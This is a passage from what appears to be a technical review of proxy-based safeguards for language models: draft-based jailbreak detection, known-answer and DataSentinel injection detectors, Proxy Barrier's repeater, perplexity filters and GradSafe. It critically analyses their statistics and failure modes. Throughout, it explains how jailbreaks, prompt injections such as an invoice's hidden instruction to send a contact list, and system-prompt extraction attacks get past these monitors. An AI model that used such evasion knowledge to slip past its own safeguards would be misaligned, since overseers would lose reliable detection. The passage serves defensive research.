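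Results differed widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. Compared with the prompt-only guard, the OPT-125M version reduced missed attacks by 57% for GCG but by only 7.74% for AutoDAN. The overall figure is the plain average of these two numbers, so it excludes PAIR. Cai and colleagues report standard deviations of 32.92% for the comparison with the prompt-only guard and 44.65% for the comparison with the guard that reads the reply.

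The larger standard deviation implies that the safeguard sometimes missed more attacks than the guard that read the real reply. The average reduction of 17.38% covers six combinations of generator and protected model. Because a reduction cannot exceed 100%, the standard deviation could be at most about 41% if none of the six reductions were negative. At least one must therefore have been negative. Cai and colleagues report that the safeguard consistently did better on Llama-3-70B, so the worse results were on Qwen1.5-72B or Phi-3-medium.

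The article does not specify whether the reductions are relative or in percentage points. The prompt-only guard missed 28.4% of AutoDAN attacks on Llama-3-70B. A relative reduction of 7.74% would leave 26.2% missed, while a reduction of 7.74 points would leave 20.7%. For GCG, a reduction of 57 points would require the prompt-only guard to have missed at least 57% of attacks on average. The wide spread is perhaps easier to explain if the figures are relative, because small differences can then look large. If one system misses 4% of attacks and another misses 6%, the second misses only two points more, but 50% more in relative terms. This suggests that the figures are relative but does not prove it. The article's conclusion adds to the confusion by applying the 17.38% figure to response time.

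A more serious problem is how Cai and colleagues count missed attacks. Their failure rate is the share of all jailbreak prompts that the safeguard lets through, whether or not the protected model would have complied. This puts a guard that reads the real reply at a disadvantage, because when the protected model refuses an attack and the guard correctly labels the refusal safe, the result counts as a failure.

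Suppose the protected model complies with 40 of 100 jailbreaks and refuses the other 60. A guard that reads its replies flags 36 of the 40 harmful replies and none of the refusals. Only four harmful replies reach the user, but the failure rate, the share of all attacks not flagged, is 64%. A safeguard based on drafts might flag 20 of the 40 successful attacks and 30 of the 60 unsuccessful ones. Its failure rate is lower, at 50%, but 20 harmful replies reach the user. The reported advantage over the guard that reads real replies may therefore come partly or wholly from flagging attacks that the protected model refused anyway. Testing this would require counting only the attacks to which the protected model gave a harmful reply.

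Cai and colleagues appear to have chosen the draft models because these reacted most strongly in the transfer tests, which used the same 50 harmful requests as the detection tests. They also tested different thresholds in the same setup. The safeguard would probably do somewhat worse on requests and attacks that were not used to make these choices. All three protected models were open, so the results do not show how well it would detect attacks on a closed commercial model.

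### Dependence on the guard

The same guard model labels replies in the transfer tests and raises the alarm in the safeguard. Its mistakes therefore affect both the evidence that small models react to attacks and the safeguard that relies on that reaction. If the guard fails to recognise a kind of harm, attacks of that kind will appear not to transfer, and the safeguard will miss them.

Chao and colleagues compared several guards and judges with the majority verdict of three experts on 300 prompts and replies. Llama Guard 2 agreed with the experts in 87.7% of cases, missing 10.9% of harmful replies and flagging 13.2% of harmless ones. The first Llama Guard missed 60.9% of harmful replies. Suppose an attack gives each of 20 independent drafts a 30% chance of being unsafe, the guard never flags a safe draft, and an attack is detected when at least four drafts are flagged. A guard that catches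 every unsafe draft would detect the attack 89% of the time, and one that misses 60.9% of them would detect it only about 20% of the time.

Replacing the guard with a general-purpose model may not help. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested three such models on 596 replies, and they found between 6% and 65% of those that people had labelled harmful. A classifier built for the task found 97.4%, but about one in six of the replies it flagged was harmless. A defender who changes the guard would have to choose the threshold again, because the new guard would label the same drafts differently.

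### Harmless prompts

The safeguard let through 98% of harmless prompts, a false-positive rate of 2%, or 200 blocked requests in every 10,000 harmless ones. The prompt-only guard let through the same share, and the guard that reads the reply let through about the same. A perplexity filter, which blocks prompts with improbable wording, let through only 88%, although it missed fewer attacks in some cases.

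In the sensitivity tests, accuracy rises with the threshold and reaches only 95% at 0.20. It should therefore be no higher than about 95% at 0.15, the threshold used for the detection results. The 98% figure may come from a different setting. If it does, a defender could not expect that accuracy and the reported detection rates at the same time. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the safeguard would block 500 of the 10,000 requests.

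The harmless prompts were also easy. They came from Just-Eval, a collection of ordinary writing, reasoning and general-knowledge tasks. Neither the small model nor the guard is likely to label a request for a recipe unsafe. Questions from nurses, security staff or crime writers would be a harder test, because they mention dangerous subjects for legitimate reasons.

Chao and colleagues provide 100 harmless requests for this purpose, each on the same subject as a harmful one. For example, they match a request for a fake charity's business plan with a request to describe businesses that have misused charitable donations. Some of the harmless requests are borderline, and companies may disagree about whether a model should refuse them.

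The guard's error rate suggests how much worse the results could be. If Llama Guard 2 wrongly flagged 13.2% of drafts and its errors were independent, about 27% of harmless prompts would have at least four of their 20 drafts labeled unsafe. If all the drafts for a prompt were identical, the figure would be 13.2%. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, because a third of Chao and colleagues' examples were harmless cases that resembled harmful ones. They still show that voting over many drafts will not necessarily correct a guard that is wrong about the subject itself.

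### Time and cost

The safeguard took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds to block an attack, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 seconds for the prompt-only guard. The guard that waited for the full reply took up to 8.8 seconds on Phi-3-medium and more than 334 seconds on Qwen1.5-72B. For Llama-3-70B, Cai and colleagues report an average saving of 97.07%. These averages include only attacks that each system blocked.

A customer of a commercial model would save less time. Cai and colleagues ran every model on a single graphics processor and limited replies to 1,024 tokens, so a reply that takes 334 seconds arrives at no more than about three tokens per second. Commercial services usually respond much faster. The delay for harmless prompts, which they put at 0.59%, would also be a larger share of a faster reply. It is about 0.6 seconds on a reply that takes 100 seconds, and the same 0.6 seconds would add about 12% if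 the protected model normally answers in five seconds.

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard that checks the prompt and then labels each token of the reply as the protected model produces it, so the application can stop a harmful reply partway through. This removes much of the wait for a complete reply, though the defender still pays for the tokens already produced and the user may have seen some of them. A fair comparison of speed would include such a guard.

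The guard probably accounts for most of the safeguard's computation. Llama Guard 2 has about 64 times as many parameters as the draft model, OPT-125M, and it reads the prompt with each of the 20 drafts. Cai and colleagues suggest stopping a draft early once unsafe intent appears, which would reduce computation for both models.

### Drafts and hidden instructions

Cai and colleagues tested only jailbreaks, and the safeguard would probably miss the invoice with the hidden instruction. Even if the small model drafts a command to send the contact list, the guard may classify this as an ordinary office task. To catch the attack, the monitor would have to compare the draft with the user's request for a summary. The small model might also fail to follow the hidden instruction because it is too weak, or write such a poor summary that the comparison reveals little. A defender who wants to detect injections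 this way needs a proxy that can follow instructions and a task whose correct output is known in advance.

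## Giving a vulnerable proxy a decoy task

A proxy's answer to the user's own request is hard to check, because many answers would be acceptable. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) tested a detector that looked for replies that could not be valid answers to the request. It missed about 16% of attacks when the request had a fixed set of answers, such as "spam" and "not spam". It missed every attack when the request was to summarise a text or correct its grammar.

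The defender knows the one correct result of a decoy task in advance. If the proxy doesn't produce that result, the untrusted text probably contained instructions, and the defender can infer this without knowing what the attacker wanted.

The proxy therefore has to fail the decoy on every text that would take over the protected model, but it doesn't otherwise have to behave like that model. It is more likely to meet this requirement if it is easier to subvert than the protected model. It must also complete the decoy when the text is harmless, because a proxy that always failed would detect every attack but also block every user.

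### Known-answer detection

In the simplest version, known-answer detection, the defender tells the proxy to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text that follows, and flags the text if the key is missing from the output. Liu and colleagues credit the method to a 2022 post by Yohei Nakajima. They included it in a benchmark whose taxonomy most later work has adopted, according to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026). In the benchmark, the key was seven random characters, so an attacker couldn't write it into the text beforehand.

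The benchmark used GPT-4 as both the proxy and the protected model. Across seven ordinary language tasks, known-answer detection missed an average of 4% of the texts containing the strongest attack and flagged 1% of clean texts. Without a defence, these attacks succeeded about 87% of the time, meaning that GPT-4's response matched the one it gave to the attacker's task alone. When asked directly whether to let a text through, GPT-4 missed no attacks but rejected between 15% and 93% of clean texts, depending on the task.

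Results for four simpler attacks were less consistent. Known-answer detection caught every instance of one, but missed 86% of another when the user's task was grammar correction. GPT-4 had repeated the key when it checked the missed texts, but during the real task it completed the attacker's task correctly for 88% of them.

### Training the proxy to be hijacked

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, attributed such failures partly to using an ordinary model as the proxy. They trained a proxy to follow injected instructions more readily, so an attack would be more likely to distract it from the key.

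Let g be the proxy, s the decoy instruction and k the key, and let s ‖ x mean s followed by x. DataSentinel flags a text x if the proxy's output, g(s ‖ x), does not contain k. Training uses a loss, ℓ, which is high when a model is unlikely to produce a given output. For the key, ℓ is the sum of −ln p over the key's tokens, where p is the probability the proxy assigns to each token. For a two-token key, the loss is 0.33 if the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, and 3.91 if they are 0.1 and 0.2.

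The training objective is

min over g { mean [ max over x′ ( −ℓ(k, g(s ‖ x′)) − α ℓ(y, f(t ‖ x′)) ) ] + β mean [ ℓ(k, g(s ‖ x)) ] }

Here x is a clean text, x′ is a text with an injection, and t is the user's instruction. The model f stands in for the protected model, and y is the output the attacker wants. α and β weight the terms, and Liu and colleagues set both to 1.

The inner maximisation simulates an attacker who knows the defence by searching for a text x′ that makes f produce y while the proxy still repeats the key. The outer minimisation then trains the proxy to be less likely to repeat the key after such texts and more likely to repeat it after clean ones. The term containing f doesn't depend on the proxy, so f affects only which attacks the proxy trains on. Solving the problem exactly would be impractical, so Liu and colleagues alternated between approximate versions of the two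 steps for three rounds.

DataSentinel used Mistral-7B as the proxy and Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the protected model. Training the proxy on 500 short news texts took about three hours on one GPU. The test covered nine published attacks and 35,700 injected texts. For each combination of attack, user's task and attacker's task, DataSentinel missed at most 7% of the injected texts, and usually none. It flagged one of 700 clean texts. Known-answer detection using Mistral-7B without this training flagged 1% to 10% of the clean texts, depending on the user's task, and missed up to 21% of the texts made by one optimised attack.

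The decoy task itself seems to help. When Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B as an ordinary classifier on similar news texts, it flagged 10% to 98% of clean texts, depending on the task. When they added simulated attacks to the training, it still flagged 30% to 72% of clean texts.

A proxy can also be much smaller than Mistral-7B. A trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct missed 1% of attacks, flagged almost no clean texts, and took 0.7 seconds per text, compared with 1.6 for Mistral-7B. The protected model took 15.3 seconds on the same hardware.

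DataSentinel detects instructions whether or not the protected model would obey them. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.92 on the attacker's sentiment-analysis task when asked directly. It scored 0.89 under a strong attack and 0.33 under the simplest one, which often failed. DataSentinel flagged nearly all the texts from both attacks.

The most relevant test for a defender of a closed model used protected models that were not involved in training the proxy. Liu and colleagues optimised attacks against OpenChat, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A proxy trained with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as f missed at most 1% of these attacks on average. The defender can thus train the proxy with an open model in place of the closed one. But all four protected models were also open, and most were close in size to Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

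DataSentinel missed at most 6% of attacks designed with knowledge of the detector for six of the seven user tasks, but it missed 87% when both the user and the attacker wanted sentiment analysis. In that case the attacker needs only misleading data, so there is no injected instruction for the proxy to follow. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) later reported a structural flaw that lets attackers defeat known-answer detection and that further training can't easily fix.

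### Repeating the whole message

*Proxy Barrier* (Ribeiro, Brito and colleagues, 2025) uses a longer decoy task, mainly to defend against system prompt leakage. The proxy has to repeat the user's entire message word for word. If the copy is close enough, the application sends the original message to the protected model; otherwise it blocks the message. In a longer conversation, the proxy repeats the full history, because an attacker might set up a trigger word in one message and use it in a later one.

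The comparison uses ROUGE-L, a measure based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. If this sequence has L words and the texts have m and n words, then

ROUGE-L F1 = 2L / (m + n)

If a proxy receives the ten-word message "Please tell me the opening hours of the city library" and answers "The library opens at nine", the two texts share only "the … library", so the score is 4/15, or 0.27. If it repeats everything except "Please", the score is 18/19, or 0.947. Proxy Barrier requires at least 0.95, so it would block the message in both cases. Ribeiro and colleagues chose this threshold to allow small formatting changes, but a message of ten words or fewer is blocked if the proxy leaves out even one word.

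The leakage test used 1,000 pairs, each with a system prompt and an attack meant to extract it. The pairs drew on 200 attack prompts, half from earlier studies and half with an added request to disguise the output, for example by translating it. A second message then claimed the model had failed and asked it to try again. Leakage counted as exact if every sentence of the system prompt appeared in the output. An LLM judge helped decide this for the disguised attacks.

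The table gives exact leakage for each protected model, first without a defence and then with two choices of repeater. The last column shows how many harmless prompts each model blocked when it acted as the repeater.

| Protected model | No defence | Same model as repeater | Llama-3-405B as repeater | Harmless prompts blocked by the same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 17.3% | 0.0% | 7% | 84.7% |
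| Llama-3-8B | 31.7% | 11.4% | 14% | 45.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 34.1% | 7.7% | 15% | 24.2% |
| Llama-3-405B | 32.4% | 10.4% | 10.4% | 19.0% |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 21.3% | 21.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 23.4% | 23.4% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4 and Gemini 2 Flash gave no protection as repeaters because they copied attacks as faithfully as other text. Llama-3-1B let nothing through because it could hardly copy anything, and it scored 0.07 for response quality. Ribeiro and colleagues measured response quality as the similarity between the defended and undefended models' answers, with 1 meaning no change.

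Llama-3-70B did better, preventing 77% of exact leaks while blocking 24% of harmless prompts. Llama-3-405B prevented 68% and blocked 19%. A filter that blocked messages at random would prevent leaks and block harmless prompts at the same rate, so both models were reacting to the attacks. Llama-3-8B was less selective, preventing 64% of leaks but blocking 46% of harmless prompts.

The paper's headline figure of 98.8% is for Llama-3-405B with a second defence added, which places tags around the system prompt and tells the model never to reveal it. The second defence alone cut exact leakage from 32.4% to 1.3%, and adding the repeater lowered it to 0.4%. The repeater helped more against partial leaks, which reveal at least 90% of the system prompt. The two defences together cut these to 4.4%, compared with 17.2% for the second defence alone.

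Application developers know their own system prompt, so they can also use a simpler filter that blocks any reply containing most of it. With Llama-3-70B as the protected model, such a filter left 3.8% exact leakage, half as much as the repeater. It allowed more partial leakage, at 28.2% compared with the repeater's 16.8%.

Results for other model families were mixed. When each model served as its own repeater, exact leakage fell from 38.7% to 21.2% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 16.5% to 9.4% for Mixtral-8x22B, but rose from 38.4% to 58.0% for Qwen3-235B. A filter that either blocks a message or forwards it unchanged shouldn't increase leakage. Ribeiro and colleagues call the Qwen3 result an outlier but don't explain it. The increase raises some doubt about how precisely the test measures the repeater's effect.

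### Why the same model can miss an attack

Ribeiro and colleagues first used the same model in both roles, reasoning that a prompt that failed on one copy should fail on the other. But attacks passed through a repeater with identical weights and succeeded against Llama-3-405B.

One reason is that the two copies have different system prompts. The repeater's prompt contains an instruction to copy the input, with examples, while the protected model's prompt describes the application. An attack may fit one set of instructions better than the other. The other reason is chance. Models can give different outputs to the same input even at settings meant to prevent this.

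To test the role of chance, Ribeiro and colleagues varied the repeater's temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token. With Llama-3-70B, exact leakage ranged from 3 to 6 as the temperature rose from 0 to 1, with no trend. It was 5 at temperature 0, where the output should vary least. This suggests that the different instructions matter more than random variation. GPT-4's behaviour in the known-answer benchmark also suggests this, since it often repeated the key but then obeyed the attacker when given a real task.

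Liu and colleagues found an even larger gap between the decoy and the real task when they used models trained to resist injections. They tested one model trained with StruQ and another trained with SecAlign, using each as both proxy and protected model in known-answer detection. Against an optimised attack, the StruQ detector missed 99% of the texts and the SecAlign detector missed 95%. The protected models completed the attacker's task for only 5% and 4% of the missed texts, respectively. But the attacks still lowered performance on the user's task, hate-speech detection, from 0.65 to 0.45 for StruQ and from 0.70 to 0.50 for SecAlign. A model that resists injections well is therefore a poor choice of proxy, even when it is also the model being protected.

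### A different repeater for a closed model

The mismatch can also help the defender. When Ribeiro and colleagues put Llama-3-405B in front of GPT-4 and Gemini 2 Flash, exact leakage fell to zero, from 23.4% for GPT-4 and 21.3% for Gemini 2 Flash. Partial leakage fell to about 1% for GPT-4 and to zero for Gemini 2 Flash. This is unusually direct evidence for a proxy monitor, because the protected models were closed and the test measured whether the attacks succeeded on them. The drawback is false alarms, which depend on the repeater and not on the model behind it. A GPT-4 application would block about 19% of the harmless prompts in the test, up from none.

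The same repeater protected the smaller Llama models less well than they protected themselves. With Llama-3-405B as the repeater, exact leakage from Llama-3-70B was 15%, about twice the rate when Llama-3-70B was its own repeater. Some attacks that Llama-3-405B copied faithfully still worked on the smaller Llama models, but almost none worked on the two closed models. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that a repeater suits protected models of equal or greater capability, and that a good one can defend any larger model. The broader claim rests on two closed models and one collection of attacks. Llama-3-405B is also expensive to run as a proxy, and it has to write out every message in full.

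A model's size doesn't reliably indicate how easy it is to subvert. Among the ten models that Liu and colleagues tested, larger ones tended to be more vulnerable, with a correlation of 0.63 between size and attack success. They suspect this is because larger models are better at following instructions, including an attacker's. An injection may fail on a small model because the model can't carry it out.

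Ribeiro and colleagues also tested the repeater on 280 jailbreaks. Without a defence, 122 worked on GPT-4 and 140 on Gemini 2 Flash, according to an LLM judge. With Llama-3-405B as the repeater, only one worked on GPT-4 and two on Gemini. The repeater's advantage over Meta's Prompt Guard 2 was slight, since Prompt Guard 2 let through three on each model and used a small fraction of the compute. The comparison doesn't cover false alarms.

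The jailbreaks may not have hijacked the repeater. Llama-3-405B has its own safety training and may have refused to copy a harmful request. A refusal scores low on ROUGE-L and triggers the same alarm. In that case the repeater works like a guard model that takes a lot of compute to run. Counting how many failed copies were refusals would help show which happened.

### Vulnerability and competence

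The harmless prompts in the false-alarm test came from Unnatural Instructions, a collection of written tasks. If a prompt asks for a list of words in reverse order, the repeater might reverse the list instead of copying the request, much as it might follow an attack's instructions. This probably explains many of the false alarms. It is also a problem for any defender who screens users' own messages, since most of those messages contain instructions.

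In a second test, Llama-3-405B blocked none of 50 synthetic conversations at any length from one to 20 turns. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that the conversation history helps the repeater recognise harmless messages. But the repeater also blocked none after a single turn, when there was no history. At a 19% alarm rate, the chance of no alarms in 50 conversations would be less than one in 10,000, so the synthetic messages must have been easier to copy.

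The difficulty of the decoy also matters. In a simplified leakage test, Ribeiro and colleagues gave Llama-3-70B four tasks. Base64 is a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols.

| Decoy task | Exact leakage | Partial leakage | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the message | 10 | 23 | 4% |
| Translate it into Spanish | 12 | 21 | 16% |
| Shuffle its words | 1 | 2 | 15% |
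| Encode it in Base64 | 0 | 0 | 56% |

Shuffling gave the best balance. It nearly eliminated leakage, though its false alarm rate was 11 points higher than that of repeating. Base64 stopped every leak, but largely because the model often couldn't do the task. The comparison rules also differ between tasks. The shuffled text had to contain only about 80% of the right words. Under an earlier rule that required a perfect match, shuffling and Base64 each blocked more than 85% of harmless prompts.

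A weaker model can serve as the proxy if the decoy task is easier. Mistral-7B was almost useless at repeating whole messages, with a response-quality score of 0.15, but it flagged at most 10% of clean texts when it only had to repeat a seven-character key. GPT-4 caught nearly all of the strongest attacks in the known-answer benchmark but none of the leakage attacks when used as a repeater. The two studies used different attacks and clean texts, so the choice of decoy may explain only part of these differences.

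Training can help the repeater catch more attacks while blocking fewer harmless prompts. Ribeiro and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to repeat 700 harmless messages and to comply with 400 attacks, half aimed at leakage and half jailbreaks. They tested it on 800 prompts designed to get past the repeater, 152 of which worked when there was no defence. The untrained repeater let through 15 successful attacks, and the trained one let through one. Training also reduced the share of harmless prompts blocked from 45.8% to 24.5%, which is about the same as for an untrained model with 70 billion parameters.

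The size of the improvement is less certain than it looks from these counts. The appendix lists many of the same attack strategies as examples of the training data, so the proxy may have been trained on similar attacks. Ribeiro and colleagues also don't specify which model was protected.

Even after training, the repeater blocked about one in four harmless prompts, while DataSentinel flagged one in 700 clean texts. Most of DataSentinel's clean texts were news sentences, film reviews and text messages, which contain few instructions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that DataSentinel may flag legitimate instructions in a chat. A decoy task is therefore better suited to screening retrieved documents than users' own messages, with office mail somewhere in between.

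## Measuring an open model's probabilities and gradients

A defender can use a proxy with public weights to obtain token probabilities and gradients, which customers of a closed model can't get from the model itself. Neither requires the proxy to generate text. The proxy computes a probability for each token in a prompt as it processes it, and a filter can use these probabilities to find text that people rarely write. The defender can also pair the prompt with a chosen reply and compute gradients, which help identify requests that the proxy has learned to refuse.

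### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text x of n tokens, it is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

PPL(x) = exp[ −(1/n) Σᵢ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ]

Here p is the probability the model assigned to token i given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10.

Suppose a model gives four tokens the probabilities 0.2, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.2. Their product is 0.001, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 1,000, or about 5.6. Adding two tokens with a probability of 0.0001 each raises it to about 68. GCG's strings raise perplexity in the same way because they are usually gibberish.

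A long ordinary prompt can hide such a string. If the same two tokens follow 100 ordinary tokens with an average perplexity of 5.6, the perplexity of the whole text is only 6.5. A filter that scores six tokens at a time would still get about 68 for the last six. Many filters therefore score short windows and flag the text if any window exceeds the threshold. But one long reference number can fill most of a window and cause a false alarm. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* describes a finer-grained approach that judges individual tokens.

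### The filters of 2023

In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) measured the perplexity of prompts with GPT-2, a small open model from 2019. They tested 1,407 prompts built with GCG against Vicuna-7B, 79 human-written jailbreaks for GPT-4, and about 175,000 harmless prompts from public datasets. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. But some harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks, especially short ones containing code, mathematics, misspellings or words in other languages.

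Because GCG prompts are long and these harmless prompts were mostly short, Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on both perplexity and length. It caught 355 of the 359 GCG attacks in the test set and, judging by the published scores, wrongly flagged only about one of some 26,000 harmless prompts. It caught none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks. The GCG detection rate may also be somewhat too high, because all the GCG prompts came from 67 harmful requests, many of which probably appeared in both the training and test sets. Alon and Kamfonas labelled prompts by the attacker's intention, so the detection rate doesn't show how many attacks would have worked on Vicuna or any other model.

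*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested a perplexity filter against GCG attacks on five open chat models with about seven billion parameters each. Each model scored the prompts sent to it, so there was no separate proxy. The threshold was the highest perplexity in a set of plain harmful requests, so the filter let all of those requests through by design. It flagged every GCG prompt on four of the models and 99% on the fifth, ChatGLM. A version that scored prompts in ten-token windows flagged every GCG prompt on all five.

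The filter also flagged an average of 6.3% of harmless instructions, or 8.9% with windows. Jain and colleagues considered this too many to reject outright, and suggested using the filter to decide which prompts need further checks. The windowed rate depended on the scoring model, ranging from 2.5% with ChatGLM to 16.2% with Guanaco. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), which uses perplexity to recognise machine-written text, found that GPT-2 was a weaker scorer than the more broadly trained GPT-Neo, particularly for languages other than English.

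### Fluent attacks

A perplexity filter can detect only attacks that look odd. Google DeepMind tested one on emails containing injected instructions, as Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. Against an attack that produces unreadable text, the filter caught 75% of the injected emails on Gemini 1.5 Flash without flagging any harmless ones. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, it caught 68% with a false-positive rate of 1%. Measuring perplexity over windows of 20 tokens worked best, and in one test it caught 81% with no false positives. The filter did poorly against an attack that writes readable instructions. Shi and colleagues also warn that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity.

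The invoice with the hidden instruction would be a hard case for such a filter. The instruction, a request to send a contact list to some address, is ordinary English, while the invoice's account numbers and payment links are not. The filter might therefore flag a genuine invoice and miss the planted sentence.

Jailbreaks have also become more fluent. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared several detectors on six kinds of jailbreak, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the protected model. The perplexity filter let through every prompt of five kinds and 62% of the GCG prompts. It reduced the share of attacks that produced a harmful reply only from 10.0% to 9.5%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak result to a threshold calibrated on other data. A lower threshold would catch more attacks but flag more harmless text, and false alarms are already a problem. The filter tested by Cai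 and colleagues (2026), which used a threshold of 175.6 from earlier work, let through 88% of harmless prompts, compared with 98% for the other guards.

### How GradSafe uses gradients

*GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) checks for conflict with a model's refusal training instead of odd wording. The method pairs each prompt with the reply "Sure" and computes the gradient of the model's loss on that reply, which shows how changes to each weight would make "Sure" more or less likely. Making a model agree to a request it has learned to refuse means working against that training, so Xie and colleagues expected different unsafe prompts to produce similar gradients on some of the weights.

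They looked for those weights in Llama-2-7B-chat, using only two safe and two unsafe prompts. The safe prompts asked for a cake recipe and a story about pets. They computed the gradient for each prompt and divided it into about 2.5 million slices, each corresponding to a row or column of one of the model's weight matrices. They then averaged each slice over the two unsafe prompts to get its reference direction.

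They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. For vectors a and b, it is

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

They kept a slice if its average similarity to the reference was more than 1 higher for the unsafe prompts than for the safe ones. For example, they would keep a slice with similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 for the unsafe prompts and −0.3 and −0.2 for the safe ones, because the averages differ by 1.1. Since a similarity can't exceed 1, the safe prompts have a negative average on every slice that passes. About 200,000 slices met the threshold.

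To check a new prompt x, GradSafe computes its gradient for the reply "Sure" and averages the similarities over the selected slices:

S(x) = (1/|K|) Σ cos(gₛ(x), rₛ), summed over the slices s in K

K is the set of selected slices, gₛ(x) is the new prompt's gradient on slice s, and rₛ is the reference. GradSafe flags the prompt if S(x) exceeds 0.25. The method doesn't require generating any text or training the model further.

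Xie and colleagues tested GradSafe on ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts, and XSTest, which pairs unsafe questions with safe ones that resemble them. They reported the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of alarms that are correct and recall is the share of unsafe prompts caught. GradSafe scored 0.755 on ToxicChat and 0.936 on XSTest, compared with 0.635 and 0.889 for Llama Guard. At the 0.25 threshold, it caught 66.7% of the unsafe prompts in ToxicChat, and 75.3% of its alarms were correct. On XSTest it caught 95%, but it also flagged about 32 of the 250 safe questions, based on the published rates.

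These tests measured detection of unsafe requests more than detection of jailbreaks. ToxicChat includes some jailbreaks, but XSTest consists of short, plain questions. Xie and colleagues use "unsafe" and "jailbreak" interchangeably, and they didn't test whether the prompts succeeded on a protected model.

Other experiments support the explanation that GradSafe depends on refusal training. When Xie and colleagues replaced the chat model with Llama-2 from before its safety training, the XSTest score fell from 0.936 to 0.574. Random scores would give about 0.44, the share of unsafe prompts in the set. Replacing "Sure" with "I'm sorry" lowered the score only to 0.914, but the neutral reply "I" lowered it to 0.687. The choice of unsafe reference prompts also mattered. Random pairs gave an average score of 0.911, with a standard deviation of 0.042, and using ten prompts raised the average to 0.932.

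### Later tests of GradSafe

Zhang and colleagues also tested GradSafe. In the table, an attack "worked" if the final reply was harmful. MultiJail uses several languages, and ActorAttack spreads the attack over several messages.

| Attack | Worked with no defence | Let through by GradSafe | Worked despite GradSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 7.8% | 61.0% | 7.7% |
| GCG | 13.0% | 78.0% | 13.0% |
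| AutoDAN | 2.0% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| DrAttack | 10.0% | 42.0% | 10.0% |
| MultiJail | 4.4% | 91.8% | 4.4% |
| ActorAttack | 22.7% | 99.3% | 22.7% |
| Average | 10.0% | 62.9% | 9.8% |

GradSafe blocked more than a third of the attacks, but nearly all of those would have failed anyway. With DrAttack, for example, it blocked 58% of the prompts without reducing the share that succeeded. This may be because a disguise good enough to avoid a refusal also avoids the gradient pattern associated with refusal. Zhang and colleagues were testing GradSafe as a competitor to their own detector, and a different threshold might have improved its results. GradSafe also added 3.2 seconds per prompt and used about 50 gigabytes of additional memory, while the perplexity filter took 0.2 seconds.

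*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) applied GradSafe to conversations, using gradients from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to score the user's messages in windows of three. For 537 human-written jailbreak conversations, the AUROC was 0.98 when the harmless examples were 183 synthetic conversations about subjects such as cooking and travel. It fell to 0.76 when 2,000 real conversations replaced them. A threshold that flagged 8.7% of the synthetic conversations flagged 90.9% of the real ones. Some of the real conversations contained jailbreak templates, so not all of those flags were false alarms, but a service could hardly use a filter that flags nine in ten conversations.

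Longer context diluted the gradient signal, much as ordinary text dilutes perplexity. Scoring each message separately gave an AUROC of 0.81, while scoring all the user's messages together gave 0.74. Even with separate scoring, a threshold that flagged 10% of harmless conversations caught only 51% of attacks.

GradSafe did worst on attacks known to have succeeded. Sheta and colleagues used Crescendo, an automated method that starts with innocent questions and gradually escalates, to produce 149 successful attacks on Llama 3.1 8B. When GradSafe scored each message separately, its AUROC was 0.50, no better than guessing. The AUROC was 0.31 when it scored windows of three messages, so the attacks usually scored lower than ordinary conversations. Sheta and colleagues point out that the attacker's messages are neutral and formal, while the harmful material appears in the model's replies, which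 GradSafe doesn't analyze.

They then repeated the test of human-written jailbreaks on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, selecting new weights and computing a new reference. The best AUROC was 0.59, so safety training is not enough to make a model a good source of gradients. The threshold chosen for Llama on synthetic conversations didn't carry over either. On Qwen, it flagged between 39% and 83% of real harmless conversations, depending on the window.

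### What each score requires of the proxy

A perplexity filter needs a scoring model that predicts the application's normal text well, and attacks that differ from that text. The scoring model doesn't have to resemble the protected model. GCG strings are gibberish, so GPT-2 can detect them whichever model the attacker targeted. But a flag is almost no help in predicting whether the attack would work. In tests by Jain and colleagues, GCG succeeded on ChatGLM only 4% of the time, yet the filter flagged nearly all the attempts.

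A gradient score depends on how developers trained a particular model to refuse. For it to protect a closed model, the proxy must have learned to refuse the same kinds of request, and its gradients must still show the conflict when the attacker disguises the request. The defender can test the proxy by collecting attacks that succeeded on the closed model and measuring how many the proxy's score flags. The defender can't compare the two models' gradients without access to the closed model's, and Xie and colleagues couldn't apply GradSafe to GPT-4 for the same reason.

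GradSafe needs a proxy that refuses firmly, and it hardly works on a model without safety training. A decoy task, by contrast, works best with a proxy that is easy to subvert. Relying on refusals also limits GradSafe against prompt injection. A model has little reason to refuse a request to send a contact list, so the planted line in the invoice would probably not produce the gradient pattern that GradSafe detects.

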